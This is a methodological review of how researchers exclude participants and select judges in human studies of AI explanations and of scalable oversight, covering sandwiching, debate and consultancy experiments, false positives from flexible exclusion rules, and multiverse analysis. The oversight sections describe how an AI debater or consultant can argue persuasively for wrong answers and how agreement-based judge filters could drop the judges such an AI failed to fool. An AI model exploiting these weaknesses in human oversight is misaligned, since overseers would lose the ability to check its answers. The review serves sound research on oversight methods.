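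The high failure rate in the visualisation study should not have been a surprise, because 22 of 63 people (35%) in the 2025 study had already failed at least one of the same checks. The paper doesn't break these failures down by question, but the researchers could have done so before reusing the checks ten months later.

A failure rate can't show why people failed a check. Curran and Hauser (2019) had people talk aloud as they answered items meant to have only one sensible response, such as "I am paid biweekly by leprechauns". People occasionally had valid reasons for the supposedly wrong answer, much more often on some items than others. Curran and Hauser also found that purpose-built items worked better than ad hoc ones, so items written as checks and tested in earlier research tend to be safer.

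Researchers can also test whether people who fail a check behave carelessly elsewhere. Gummer, Roßmann and Silber, in *Using Instructed Response Items as Attention Checks in Web Surveys*, compared failures with signs such as rushing, giving the same answer to a whole block of questions, and contradicting oneself. Truss and colleagues made similar comparisons, using the other two checks and completion times, after the high failure rate made them suspect the date question. *Attention checks and how to use them* (2023) recommends using more than one check together with response times. More checks help only if failing a single one isn't enough to exclude a participant. Otherwise, one bad question can remove a large part of the sample.

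### Careless, agreeable and obliging answers

Both outcomes in this study were self-ratings, which people can raise without understanding anything. The explanation of the circuit board was about 200 words long and would take about 50 seconds to read. The median time on that page was 14.8 seconds with the text and 16.0 without it, so most people can't have read it all. Yet their self-rated understanding rose by 0.53 points, the largest gain of the seven. Some may have skimmed and found the sentence they needed. Others may have felt better informed just because an explanation was there, or because it ended with the accuracy gains that Senoner and colleagues measured in their factory study.

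People who agree with everything shrink the measured effect, as random clickers do, because they give the same high ratings with and without text. People who guess that the researchers hope the text will help, and give ratings to match, make the effect larger. They have probably read the questions carefully and would pass any attention check, so stricter screening would increase their share of the sample. A larger effect among those who pass is therefore weak evidence that screening has made the estimate more accurate. A task with right and wrong answers has less of this problem, because wanting to please the researchers doesn't help anyone spot a faulty component.

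Truss and colleagues call keeping every participant the more conservative choice. That is reasonable for the average effects, which careless participants mostly dilute. It is less safe for the study's third finding, that people whose understanding rose more also gained more trust, because careless answers can create a correlation between two ratings. *Careless Responding* reanalysed data from three prominent articles and found that many of their effects would have been inflated, some dramatically, without strict screening.

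In the 2026 study, the link between ratings of understanding and trust does not seem to have come from the people who failed the checks. Each extra point of understanding went with an increase of 0.68 points in trust among all participants and 0.79 among those who passed. In the 2025 study, the increase fell from 0.59 to 0.47 when the researchers excluded those who had failed. The checks were too poor for either change to reveal much about carelessness.

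## Choosing the human judges in experiments on overseeing AI

In the studies described so far, researchers mostly removed people who did badly, but in experiments on overseeing AI they have also removed people for doing too well. These experiments test whether people can supervise an AI system that knows more than they do, a problem that AI safety researchers call scalable oversight. Someone who already knows the answers can't help test this, so researchers consider the judges' ability when they design the experiment.

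One common design is sandwiching, which Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which an AI does better than the participants but worse than experts. The participants use the AI to get the best answers they can, without help from the experts. The researchers then compare those answers with the experts' answers or an existing answer key.

### Removing the two best participants

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues tried this design with ten people hired through Surge AI, a data-labelling company. Five of them answered specialised exam questions from the MMLU test. The other five answered questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words from the QuALITY dataset, with five minutes per question. Every question had four options. Each person answered 100 questions while chatting with a 2022 language model, then a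 different 100 without it.

In each group, one person did far better unaided than the other four, scoring 84% against an average of 57% in the group answering exam questions and 89% against 49% in the group answering questions about stories. Bowman and colleagues left both people out of the results, arguing that including them would probably have broken the design's main assumption, that participants lack some knowledge or skill that the model can supply. They couldn't fully rule out cheating, but their other dealings with the two suggested that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

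| | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Four people without the model | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Best result from the model alone | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| The same four people with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Gain from assistance (points) | 18.2 | 28.2 |

Putting the two people back raises the unaided averages to about 62.6% and 56.7%. The paper doesn't report how the two did with the model's help, so we can only calculate bounds on the gain for all five people. The next table shows the recalculated results under three assumptions about the missing score.

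| Removed person's score with the model | Gain, exam questions | Gain, stories |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17.8 | 24.8 |
| The same as without the model | 14.6 | 22.6 |
| 71%, about the lowest score among the others | 12.0 | 19.0 |

The exclusions therefore raised the reported gains by at least 0.4 and 3.4 points, and perhaps by 6 and 9, but there would still have been gains without them. The average gain on the exam questions would have disappeared only if the removed person had scored about 11% with the model's help, which is worse than guessing.

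Bowman and colleagues call this a "real but unavoidable selection effect" and point out that it makes cases where assistance fails harder to see, but they could probably have avoided it. The unaided phase came last, so they chose whom to remove after they had all the data, using the unaided scores that made up half of their comparison. They could have kept the choice independent of the results by giving people a short unaided test on other questions before the study and admitting only those who scored no higher than a set maximum.

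### What the remaining judges already knew

Even the people who stayed in the sample knew many of the answers. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the conversations and suspected that participants had answered the exam questions themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the model said. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and a second dataset from the same researchers showed a larger gap. If careful questioning had produced the gains, correct answers should have followed longer conversations. This evidence is fairly weak, because people also ask more about hard questions, which they are more likely to get wrong.

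A rough calculation supports the suspicion better. Let k be the share of questions a person knows and m the model's accuracy. Someone who guesses among four options when unsure, and who copies the model when it is available, will score

without the model: k + (1 − k) / 4

with the model: k + (1 − k) × m.

An unaided score of 57.2% implies that k is about 43%, and the model, asked directly, also happened to score 57.2%. With these values, the copying strategy would give an assisted score of 75.6%, and the actual score was 75.4%. For the stories it would give 72.0%, well below the actual 76.8%, so participants there probably did something more useful than copying. Several reported asking the model for quotes and checking them in the text. Recchia and colleagues likewise found no link between conversation length and accuracy on the stories.

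The calculation assumes that the model does equally well on questions people know and questions they don't. It probably does worse on the ones they don't know, so there may have been some real scrutiny on the exam questions too.

If people do use this strategy, the choice of judges affects the study's two main results in opposite directions:

- gain over working alone = (1 − k) × (m − ¼)
- advantage over the model alone = k × (1 − m)

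Removing the most knowledgeable person lowers the average k, which increases the first result and shrinks the second. Bowman and colleagues' exclusions therefore favored the claim that the model helps people, but probably worked against the claim that people with a model beat the model alone. The second formula shows why Recchia and colleagues doubt that the advantage over the model alone will last. With k at 43%, the advantage falls from 18 points when the model is right 57% of the time to 2 points when it is right 95% of the time.

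### Crowdworkers judging short arguments

Debate is a more structured way to oversee an AI. Two debaters argue for rival answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. Proponents hope that true answers are easier to defend than false ones, and that each debater will expose the other's mistakes.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) ran an early test with human debaters in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. Fourteen freelance writers read QuALITY stories and wrote short arguments, each with up to three quotes, for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one. The judges were Mechanical Turk workers with at least 5,000 completed tasks and a 98% approval rating. They also had to score at least 90% on a reading test of ten questions about five short passages. Of the 400 people who took the test, 249 passed, and 194 of those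 went on to judge.

Judges had 90 seconds with the story. Depending on the round, they saw the story alone, with both sides' quotes, or with both the quotes and the arguments. They were most accurate with the quotes and no arguments. On the largest set of questions, about half of the total, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with quotes, and 71.7% with quotes and arguments.

Careless judging is unlikely to explain this result. About one task in ten was a catch trial, which usually paired the wrong answer with an argument or quotes from a different question. Workers who scored below 60% after at least five of these lost access to further tasks. Only 6.2% of workers did, and the median score on catch trials was 88.9%.

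In a survey of 91 of the judges, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or had given up on them as misleading. Ignoring the arguments was not associated with better or worse accuracy, so excluding these people would probably not have revealed a benefit from the arguments.

### Trained judges and AI debaters

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found a clear benefit from debate with questions from the same dataset. The debaters were AI models, mainly GPT-4-Turbo. The judges saw only the debaters' arguments and quotes, not the story itself, and a label showed whether each quote really came from the text. The main comparison was with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

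The researchers recruited 30 people through Pareto, a platform that finds workers by referral, and paid them $35 an hour. They asked for fluent English and strong general reasoning. In the first week, the recruits practised on 24 easier questions, split equally between two versions of debate and two of consultancy, and learned the right answer after each one. In the second week, they judged 24 hard questions without feedback, and the researchers used these judgements to decide who could stay.

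The researchers removed everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the other judges, and everyone whose written explanations they rated as low in quality, which left 21 of the 30 judges. A quarter of 30 is seven or eight, so poor explanations alone can account for only one or two of the nine removals. The researchers avoided filtering on accuracy because they wanted a method that would work when nobody knows the right answers. When they checked accuracy afterwards, it ranked people in nearly the same order as agreement did, so in practice the filter selected for accuracy.

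The 21 judges then worked through seven smaller experiments while the researchers refined the set-up. By the main experiment, each had made about 160 judgements in these formats, including those from the two weeks of training and filtering.

| Format | Judges' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Debate | 88% |
| Consultancy | 78% |
| No arguments or quotes | 60% |

Debate beat consultancy significantly both when judges could ask questions (p = 0.048) and when they only read a transcript (p = 0.001). The 60% figure is less directly comparable because it comes from a later experiment, which used 24 questions that were not among the main experiment's 47.

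Every judge worked in every format, so the filter could not have given one format better judges. It could still have selected people who do better in one format than in another. Someone who is confused by debates but not fooled by consultants might have disagreed with the consensus and been removed, and so might someone with the opposite weakness. If all nine removed people had stayed and guessed at random in both formats, debate's advantage would have been 7 points instead of 10. To erase the advantage, they would have had to do about 23 points better with a consultant than with a debate, which seems very unlikely.

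Choosing judges by agreement carries a different risk outside the laboratory. The method works when most judges are right most of the time. If an AI is persuasive enough to fool most of them on some kind of question, the filter would remove the judges who weren't fooled, because they disagree with the consensus. Khan and colleagues could check that this hadn't happened because they had the answers, but people supervising an AI on questions that nobody can answer could not.

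Judges still had lapses of attention despite being selected and trained. The researchers read every transcript that had led a judge to the wrong answer. In 25% of the wrong debate verdicts, the judge had misread something or overlooked key evidence. Since 12% of debate verdicts were wrong, that is about 3% of all debates. More often, in 67% of the wrong verdicts, the debater with the right answer had chosen quotes poorly.

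### Did the judges make the difference?

The two experiments differed in almost every respect besides their choice of judges, so we can't conclude from them that trained and filtered judges can use debates while ordinary crowdworkers can't.

| | Parrish and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 194 crowdworkers who passed a reading test | 21 of 30 vetted workers, after training and a filter |
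| Debaters | Freelance writers | AI models |
| Turns | One, with neither side seeing the other's argument | Three rounds, with replies |
| Access to the story | All of it, for 90 seconds | Only the debaters' quotes |
| Feedback during the main task | After every question | None |
| Comparison | The same quotes without arguments, or the story alone | One AI adviser, or no help |

The last row may matter most. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments add anything to quotes, while Khan and colleagues asked whether a debate is better than one adviser or no adviser, so their answers could both be right. Quotes helped the crowdworkers too, and 81% of the trained judges who filled in a feedback form said they relied mostly on quotes. Khan and colleagues tested quotes without arguments only on AI judges, which, like the crowdworkers, did better with quotes alone than with quotes and arguments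 together.

The contrast in training on the tested formats is also smaller than it first appears, because the crowdworkers learned whether they were right after every question and so practised as they went. Their accuracy rose by about 4 points between their first ten tasks and their last ten. The rise was similar in all three conditions, so practice made them better at the task without making the arguments more useful. Parrish and colleagues also screened a separate group of pilot judges on the tested formats, who had to beat chance in at least two of the three conditions and miss no more than one catch trial. The researchers kept the pilot judges' answers out of the main results and used them to set the writers' bonuses.

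There is better evidence that the debaters matter. When Khan and colleagues replaced their strongest AI debaters with two weaker ones, human judges became less accurate, although the questions also changed. Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, compared debate with consultancy on QuALITY questions, mostly with human debaters. Recchia and colleagues cite that work as evidence that debate beats consultancy, but Khan and colleagues say it found no benefit when the debaters were AI models. So whether debate helps can depend on who is debating, even within a single research project.

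Debaters' replies to each other probably matter too. Parrish and colleagues suspected that their arguments failed because neither writer could point out flaws in what the other had written. Khan and colleagues found that in 26% of the wrong debate verdicts they analyzed, the debater with the right answer had not responded properly to the opponent.

Researchers could isolate the effect of judge selection fairly easily by showing the same debate transcripts to trained judges, to crowdworkers who had passed only a reading test, and to the people the filter had removed. Neither experiment did this, so it is unclear how much of the difference between their results comes from screening.

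### Judges who know what the AI thinks

In consultancy, the adviser is wrong half the time, so a judge has no reason to trust it. Real AI systems are usually right, and people know this. Recchia and colleagues studied judges who knew that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Each question had two options and covered law, medicine or the invented language Lojban. The AI's own answer was right for 75% of the questions.

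The first experiment had 192 participants from Prolific, who each answered four questions with help from GPT-3.5. The researchers had planned to recruit people who had already taken a test of logical reasoning. Too few of them came back, so the researchers opened the study to other Prolific users in the UK with a 97% approval rate, a fallback they had preregistered. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before they talked to the model to 71% afterwards, which was significantly below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's answer.

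One exclusion rule may have contributed to this shortfall. The researchers replaced anyone who averaged less than two minutes per question, which could have removed people who copied the AI's answers and would have scored above average. The paper doesn't report how many people the rule removed, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate. This did not significantly improve overall accuracy (73% against 69%), but these participants did better on the questions the AI had got wrong. The researchers had not planned that second comparison. The two-minute rule could also have removed different kinds of people from the two groups, because the extra arguments take time to read.

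For the second experiment, the researchers wanted more committed judges. They chose 106 freelancers on the platform Upwork who had completed a small version of the task and whom a project manager or the lead researcher considered punctual, committed and co-operative. Over several weeks, each freelancer answered 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research for each. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and half also saw six questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check it. Substitutes could bypass the screening because the rules allowed them, and at least one participant passed the work to someone else.

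Accuracy was 73% with the extra guidance and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference. In both groups, people became more confident in the AI's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. Alternatively, the AI's mistakes may have been concentrated on questions where a web search misleads everyone. The research still helped somewhat, since people moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones.

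### A change of protocol halfway through

The researchers had preregistered a plan to recruit the freelancers in two waves. After the first wave, they decided the instructions and incentives had been inadequate and changed both, which was not part of the plan.

| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 67 | 39 |
| Basic pay | $17.50 per question | $17.50 per question, plus $20 |
| Bonus | $100 for writing down their reasoning | $15 per correct answer |
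| If they reached a conclusion early | Keep checking the AI's claims until 20 minutes were up | Free to stop |
| Accuracy with guidance | 72% | 75% |
| Accuracy without guidance | 74% | 74% |
| p-value for the difference | 0.027 | 0.54 |

Taken alone, the first wave suggests that the guidance did harm, and the second suggests that it had no effect. The sign of the estimate changed, but it would be wrong to attribute this to screening, because the people, the pay and the instructions all changed together, while the standard for choosing people apparently stayed the same. The effects in the two waves may not differ at all. A rough calculation from the reported averages and spreads gives a p-value of about 0.07 for the difference between the two effects on accuracy. Recchia and colleagues report the waves both separately and together, so readers can see how much the overall result depends on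 combining them.

### Ten people without any AI

Recchia and colleagues also paid ten people to answer the same 48 questions using web searches alone. The ten averaged 73%, about the same as the people who had GPT-4's answers, but their scores varied far more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people with AI advice, and two others scored 50% and 58%.

Removing top performers could change the conclusion drawn from this small group. Bowman and colleagues removed one person in five. Removing the best two of these ten people would lower the unaided average from 73% to about 69%, and AI advice, with an average of 74%, would then appear to help. Removing the top fifth of the advised group as well would lower its average by only a point or two, because its members' scores were so similar.

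The difference in spread suggests that advice pulled almost everyone towards the AI's own 75%. If so, advice would help weak judges and hold back strong ones, and a researcher could find a benefit, no effect or harm depending on whom they recruited. The evidence for this is weak, because the researchers did not assign people at random between this group and the others, and ten people are too few to estimate a spread accurately.

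### How newer studies handle what judges already know

Some recent experiments measure what judges believe beforehand instead of excluding those who know too much. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges gave answers on ten scientific and technological discoveries before and after a debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Judges who were right from the start add nothing to this gain, so researchers don't need to exclude them to avoid mistaking prior knowledge for a benefit of debate. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the debate from the effect of thinking about the question for longer.

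The same paper reports that the benefit carried over to related subtopics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. However, this rise is not evidence of a benefit, because its p-value is 1.0.

A study can also examine judges' prior beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on contested factual claims, including claims about COVID-19, with judges who already held strong and differing views. Human judges reached 70.1% accuracy with debate. A filter based on agreement, like the one Khan and colleagues used, would suit this study poorly because it would tend to remove judges on whichever side was in the minority.

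Other studies still exclude judges for their mistakes. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested two kinds of AI assistance for people reporting illegal content online and compared both with no assistance. The researchers recruited 489 Prolific users in Germany and kept 450, with 150 in each group. They excluded people who had technical problems or who reported harmless filler posts as illegal. The second rule probably catches some careless people, but it also removes people who over-report, and over-reporting is one way human oversight can fail. The rule is also a post-treatment exclusion if the kind of assistance affects how readily people report, and the equal group sizes would hide any uneven losses.

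## Exclusion rules fixed in advance, changed later, or compared with alternatives

Researchers who choose among several reasonable exclusion rules after seeing the results have several chances to find an effect that doesn't exist. Preregistration should remove that choice, but recent plans have contained vague rules and rules that nobody could apply. The alternative is to publish the results under many rules, which also has problems.

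### How choice produces false positives

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, called choices such as which observations to exclude "researcher degrees of freedom". They looked at about 30 psychology articles and found that reaction times counted as too fast if they were among the fastest 2.5%, more than two standard deviations below the mean, or under 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds, depending on the article. None of these rules is necessarily wrong, so researchers can easily persuade themselves that the one giving a significant result is the best.

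"False-Positive Psychology" reports an experiment showing how far flexible data collection and analysis can distort a result. Students who heard the Beatles song "When I'm Sixty-Four" were almost a year and a half younger than students who heard another song (p = 0.040). The first write-up mentioned 20 students, but the researchers had tested 34, left out a third song, checked the results after about every ten people, and adjusted for the students' fathers' ages.

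A small calculation shows how much exclusion rules alone can contribute. If explanations have no effect, a test at the 0.05 threshold is still significant 5% of the time. With k independent tests, the chance that at least one is significant is

1 − 0.95ᵏ,

which is 34% for eight tests. But analyses that differ only in whom they exclude share most of their participants, so their results are correlated and the chance rises less. For a rule that removes people at random,

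correlation between the results with and without the rule = √(share of people kept).

Dropping a fifth of the sample gives a correlation of √0.8 ≈ 0.89. The table shows the chance of at least one false positive when exclusions are random and equally common in both groups.

| What the researcher can choose between | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|
| One fixed analysis | 5% |
| Keeping everyone, or dropping a fifth | 7.1% |
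| Keeping everyone, or dropping a third | 7.7% |
| All eight combinations of three rules, each removing a different tenth | about 11% |
| Eight independent tests, for comparison | 34% |

Simmons and colleagues got the same 7.7% when they simulated a researcher who tests 20 people per group and adds ten more to each if the result isn't significant. They did not simulate exclusions, but the mathematics is identical because in both cases one analysis uses two-thirds of the people in the other.

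Rules that target extreme scores can do more damage, because they remove the people who influence the result most. In *Big little lies*, Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023) simulated researchers who tried up to 12 methods of detecting outliers, each in at least three ways, until a result was significant. With all 12 methods, the false-positive rate reached almost 30%, and larger samples hardly lowered it. They also cite a survey in which 38.2% of researchers admitted deciding whether to exclude data after looking at how doing so would affect the results.

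*Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* points out that trying several exclusion rules also makes real effects easier to detect. But a reader who sees only the analysis that found an effect can't tell whether that effect is real.

Simmons and colleagues proposed requiring anyone who excludes data to also report the results with those data included. Ma and colleagues do not ask for this second set of results in their evaluation card for explanation studies.

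### An AI lie detector and a memory question

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* reports a preregistered experiment in which people judged whether short accounts of events such as car accidents were true. They saw a fictitious AI's verdict on a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true) and gave their own on the same scale. The AI was 54% accurate for some participants and 89% accurate for others. It gave no reasons, so the study is about AI advice rather than explanations.

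The exclusions reduced the sample from 493 people to 373, well below the 454 that the researchers had calculated they needed. Accepting slightly misplaced sliders made the loss smaller. Removing people who wrongly answered the question about the AI's accuracy deserves more scrutiny because it is a post-treatment exclusion. Participants answered the question after the task, and the AI's accuracy was what differed between the two groups.

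Another rule could not have excluded anyone, because its cutoff was a negative time, about −82 minutes. It applied to people who finished more than two standard deviations faster than average. The average was 21.5 minutes and the standard deviation was 51.9, presumably because a few sessions were very long.

The researchers repeated their main analysis with everyone included. The table shows F-values, which measure how large an effect is relative to noise. If the 120 excluded people had responded like the rest, the larger sample would have raised the F-values to roughly the figures in the third column.

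| What affected how far people moved from the AI's verdict | 373 people | 493 people, if all had responded alike | 493 people, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and confidence together | 143.6 | 190 | 193.0 |
| Verdict and accuracy together | 41.2 | 54 | 26.7 |
| Verdict, confidence and accuracy together | 4.2 | 5.2 | 2.9 |

The study used a significance threshold of 0.01, so the last effect was significant with exclusions (p ≈ 0.002) but not without them (p ≈ 0.02). At the more common threshold of 0.05, it would have been significant in both analyses.

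The table suggests that the excluded people responded to the AI's confidence about as strongly as everyone else, but the decline in the other two rows is roughly what we would expect if the AI's accuracy made no difference to them. That is unsurprising for people who couldn't say what the accuracy was. This is a narrower finding than the researchers' conclusion that participants' attention was important. We can't tell from the published comparison how much of the change came from the memory question and how much from the slider check.

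Keeping everyone could also inflate this study's main finding, that people moved further from the AI's verdict when the AI was more confident. Participants answered on a slider that started at zero, so someone who never moved it would be 5 points from a verdict of −5 and 45 points from a verdict of −45, and would seem to reject confident judgements. Among the people in the main analysis, the average distance from the less accurate AI's accusations rose from 6 points at the lowest confidence to 40 at the highest. Few of them can have left the slider untouched throughout, since the researchers found only two people who gave more than three identical answers in a row. But anyone who judged the stories without paying much attention to the AI would produce a similar pattern.

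### Plans that left room for judgement

The next two studies are not about AI explanations, but a user study of explanations could easily have the same problems.

In the three experiments of *Mixed Uncertainty in One View*, people used wind forecasts to decide whether to switch off an electrical circuit to prevent a fire. The researchers planned to exclude people who failed an attention check only if they "meaningfully skewed our results". To apply this rule, they had to see the results with and without those people before choosing between them, which raises the false-positive rate. The rule did no harm here because they kept everyone and published the comparisons.

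In the third experiment, three of the model's roughly three dozen coefficients crossed the researchers' threshold for a meaningful effect. With that many coefficients, a slightly different sample will often move a few across the threshold. The plan would have been clearer if it had named one of the two samples as the main one, regardless of the results, or defined "meaningfully" with a number.

Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, tested whether people care more about a policy after writing a story with an AI about how it might affect their own lives. One experiment was about science funding (1,007 people) and the other about protecting satellites from cyberattacks (894 people). The plans were detailed, but the researchers list several departures from them:

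- In the satellite experiment, they meant to exclude people with a score below 0.5 on an automated test for bots. Because of a programming error, the survey recorded no score for most participants, so the researchers applied the rule only to those who had one.
- In the science experiment, they meant to read each participant's own description of a technical problem and decide whether it was serious. They skipped this to save time, keep more people and avoid subjective decisions.
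- In the satellite experiment, they also excluded four people who had reported serious errors by private message.

Most of the effects were too large for these changes to matter. In the satellite experiment, the stories' effects on attitudes were seven to nine times their standard errors. But in the science experiment, writing a story raised support for funding by only 0.16 standard deviations more than reading a professionally written one (p = 0.046). Replacing a few participants could have made that result statistically non-significant. Keeping people whose software had failed would probably weaken the effect, so the skipped review may well have worked against the researchers' hypothesis.

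The rule about technical errors has another weakness, which the plan didn't solve. The rule could remove people only from the writing groups, because people who read the professional story never used the writing software and so couldn't report a problem with it.

In their maze experiment on explanations, Narayanan and colleagues first required crowdworkers to have an approval rate above 95% and at least 1,000 approved tasks. After 27 responses they lowered these thresholds to 90% and 500, because they had decided that an unclear free-text question, not the participants, was causing the problems they saw. The change applied to every kind of explanation, so it shouldn't favour one over another, but it meant the sample mixed two populations.

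A rule fixed in advance can still depend on who applies it. Sixt and colleagues had two annotators decide which participants' written answers showed a serious misunderstanding. The annotators' agreement was 0.55 in one study and 0.64 in the other, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Different annotators would probably have excluded somewhat different people.

Preregistration made some of these problems visible, though it prevented none of them. Without a preregistered plan, it would have been almost impossible to notice that the review of technical problems was skipped.

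### Running every defensible combination

In a multiverse analysis, researchers report the results of all the reasonable ways of analysing their data. They list the defensible options for each decision and run the same analysis on every combination. They usually plot the estimates in order of size, with confidence intervals, and mark which options produced each one. The eight versions of the heatmap result that Senoner and colleagues published are a small multiverse.

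The lie-detector study could have a larger one:

| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Slider check | ignore it; accept answers within two points; require the exact position |
| Memory of the AI's accuracy | ignore it; require the right answer |
| Identical answers in a row | keep these people; remove them |
| Very fast people | keep them; use the rule based on the mean; use a rule based on the median |

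This gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 combinations. The median-based rule could be the one Ashkinaze and colleagues used, which excludes people whose time is more than three scaled median absolute deviations below the median. The median absolute deviation is the typical distance from the median, and a few very long sessions barely change it, so this rule is less likely to produce a negative cutoff.

Readers can first check whether all the estimates have the same sign, then whether the range matters in practice. A range of 5 to 7 points could support the same decision throughout, but a range of 0 to 7 could not. If a result loses significance in some combinations, the estimate may have shrunk, or the smaller sample may have widened the interval around an unchanged estimate. Only a smaller estimate suggests that the excluded people responded differently.

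Comparisons of exclusion rules are often most useful when they show which rule changes the results. In the lie-detector study, if the three-way effect weakened only when the researchers kept people who failed the memory question, the effect would depend on people who remembered the accuracy. If it weakened only when they kept people who failed the slider check, general carelessness would be a better explanation. The two published analyses apply either every exclusion or none, so they can't separate these explanations.

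The combinations are not independent evidence because they reuse the same data, so 30 significant results out of 36 do not mean that an effect is 83% likely to exist. To test the whole set at once, researchers can randomly shuffle which participants count as having seen the explanation, rerun every combination, and repeat this many times. They can then see how often chance alone produces at least as many significant results as the real data did.

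For a multiverse analysis, researchers also need to know which participants each rule removed. Pegler and colleagues published how many participants each rule removed and how many were removed by both of their main rules, so readers can easily work out the size of every version of the sample.

| Rules applied | Exploratory study | Confirmatory study |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 114 | 87 |
| Remove people who missed both catch trials | 100 | 86 |
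| Remove people who misused the "duplicated" button | 84 | 74 |
| Both | 73 | 73 |

The catch trials removed only one person in the confirmatory study, so applying that rule could hardly change the results. Both rules could matter in the exploratory study.

### Bad rules with equal weight

The main objection to multiverse analysis is that it can give bad rules the same weight as good ones. In the invented study, explanations do nothing, but dropping people in the explanation group who fail a question about the explanations creates a gain of 3.3 points. If half the combinations use that rule, half will show a gain of 3.3 points and the rest will show zero. With a large enough sample, about half the results will be significant. A reader might conclude that the evidence is mixed and the true effect is about 1.7 points, when the true effect is zero and the 3.3-point estimates come from a known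 error in the exclusion rule.

Bad rules can also make a real effect look fragile. In the earlier overreliance example, a 6-point benefit vanished after the researchers removed everyone who had accepted all the AI's advice. If a multiverse analysis used this rule in half its combinations, the benefit would seem to depend on an arbitrary choice, even though the rule had removed the behaviour under study.

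Researchers who use different but sound exclusion rules may be measuring different effects. In the earlier dilution example, the effect was 5.6 points among all participants and 8 points among those who read the explanation. Both figures are correct, but their average is not the effect for either group.

Counting combinations can also give one choice extra weight for no good reason. In the lie-detector example, the speed rule based on the mean removes nobody, so 12 of the 36 combinations exactly repeat 12 others, and keeping very fast people counts twice as much as removing them. Researchers could pad a multiverse with trivial options to make a result look sturdy, or with extreme ones to make it look weak.

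These objections are good reasons not to average the results from different exclusion rules or count how many are significant. They are weaker reasons to report only one analysis, because that analysis may also use a bad rule, and readers would have no other results to compare it with. Researchers can avoid most of these problems by justifying each rule, listing the rules before they see the data, and grouping post-treatment exclusions separately. They should still name one main analysis.

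### Has another rule overturned a published result?

No well-known reanalysis of public data on AI explanations has found that a different exclusion rule changed the sign or significance of an effect, though less prominent ones may exist. The nearest cases come from researchers checking their own work. In the lie-detector study, a result lost significance when the researchers included everyone, but that study did not test explanations. In Senoner and colleagues' factory experiment, putting one excluded worker back reduced the gain in defects found from 11.0 points to 8.6, which was still positive but narrowly missed significance.

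The lack of known reversals is weak evidence that exclusion rules are harmless, because few datasets allow a proper test. Researchers need the excluded people's answers, which many studies never collected. For example, Ma and colleagues disqualified people before the task began, so no reanalysis can show how those people would have used the explanations.

Two public datasets on explanations would allow a test:

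- Zimmermann and colleagues released the trials that they left out of their 2023 study of image models. Someone could check whether real photographs still help more than generated images when those trials are included.
- Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues released the nearly complete data from their apartment-price experiments. Someone could see whether the harm from transparency disappears under a common rule, such as removing very fast participants. That would show how much damage the rule can do, not that the original finding was wrong.

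Two other studies have suitable data, if the researchers will share them. Sixt and colleagues' main study has data from the people whom the annotators removed, and the 2018 study of rule-based explanations has data from the people who failed the practice questions.

Publishing data does not ensure that anyone runs such tests. Simmons and colleagues argued in 2011 that readers shouldn't have to download and analyze a dataset themselves to find out that a result depends on one choice. The original researchers can add a second row to a table in a few minutes, while an outsider may need days to work out what each column in the dataset means.

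## Who is in the pool: crowdworkers, specialists and automated respondents

Reanalysing a dataset under different exclusion rules can restore participants whom researchers removed, but it can't add people they never recruited. Most experiments on heatmaps have drawn on the same pool. Of the studies covered by *How explainable AI affects human performance*, at least 61.8% tested laypeople, mostly from Mechanical Turk, while 8.8% tested specialists in the task and 5.9% tested AI experts. Another 16.2% gave no information about their participants. Much of this evidence depends on Mechanical Turk workers, and researchers disagree about the quality of the data these workers provide.

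### Fourteen people out of 529

In 2022 Webb and Tangney reported that they could use data from only 14 of the 529 respondents they had assessed in a mental-health survey on Mechanical Turk. They concluded that only those 14 (2.6%) were "human beings", and many readers took the figure as an estimate for the whole platform. Cuskley and Sulik (2024) replied, in *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers, Not Recruitment Platforms*, that Webb and Tangney's study design had caused most of the losses.

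| Reason for removal | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Not eligible | 193 | 336 |
| Failed a quiz on the consent form | 136 | 200 |
| Did not complete the survey | 60 | 140 |
| Failed attention checks | 16 | 124 |
| Response time | 47 | 77 |
| Unusual answers to open questions | 63 | 14 |

Cuskley and Sulik give 77 as the number of people lost at the last step, but the losses would then add up to all 529 people. Probably 77 people reached that step and 63 of them failed it, and the table is based on that assumption.

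Webb and Tangney's first two rules removed 329 people before they answered the survey. Cuskley and Sulik argue that these people were never participants. If a laboratory advertises for people who speak only English and a bilingual person replies, nobody counts that person as bad data. Webb and Tangney kept 10% of the 140 people who finished.

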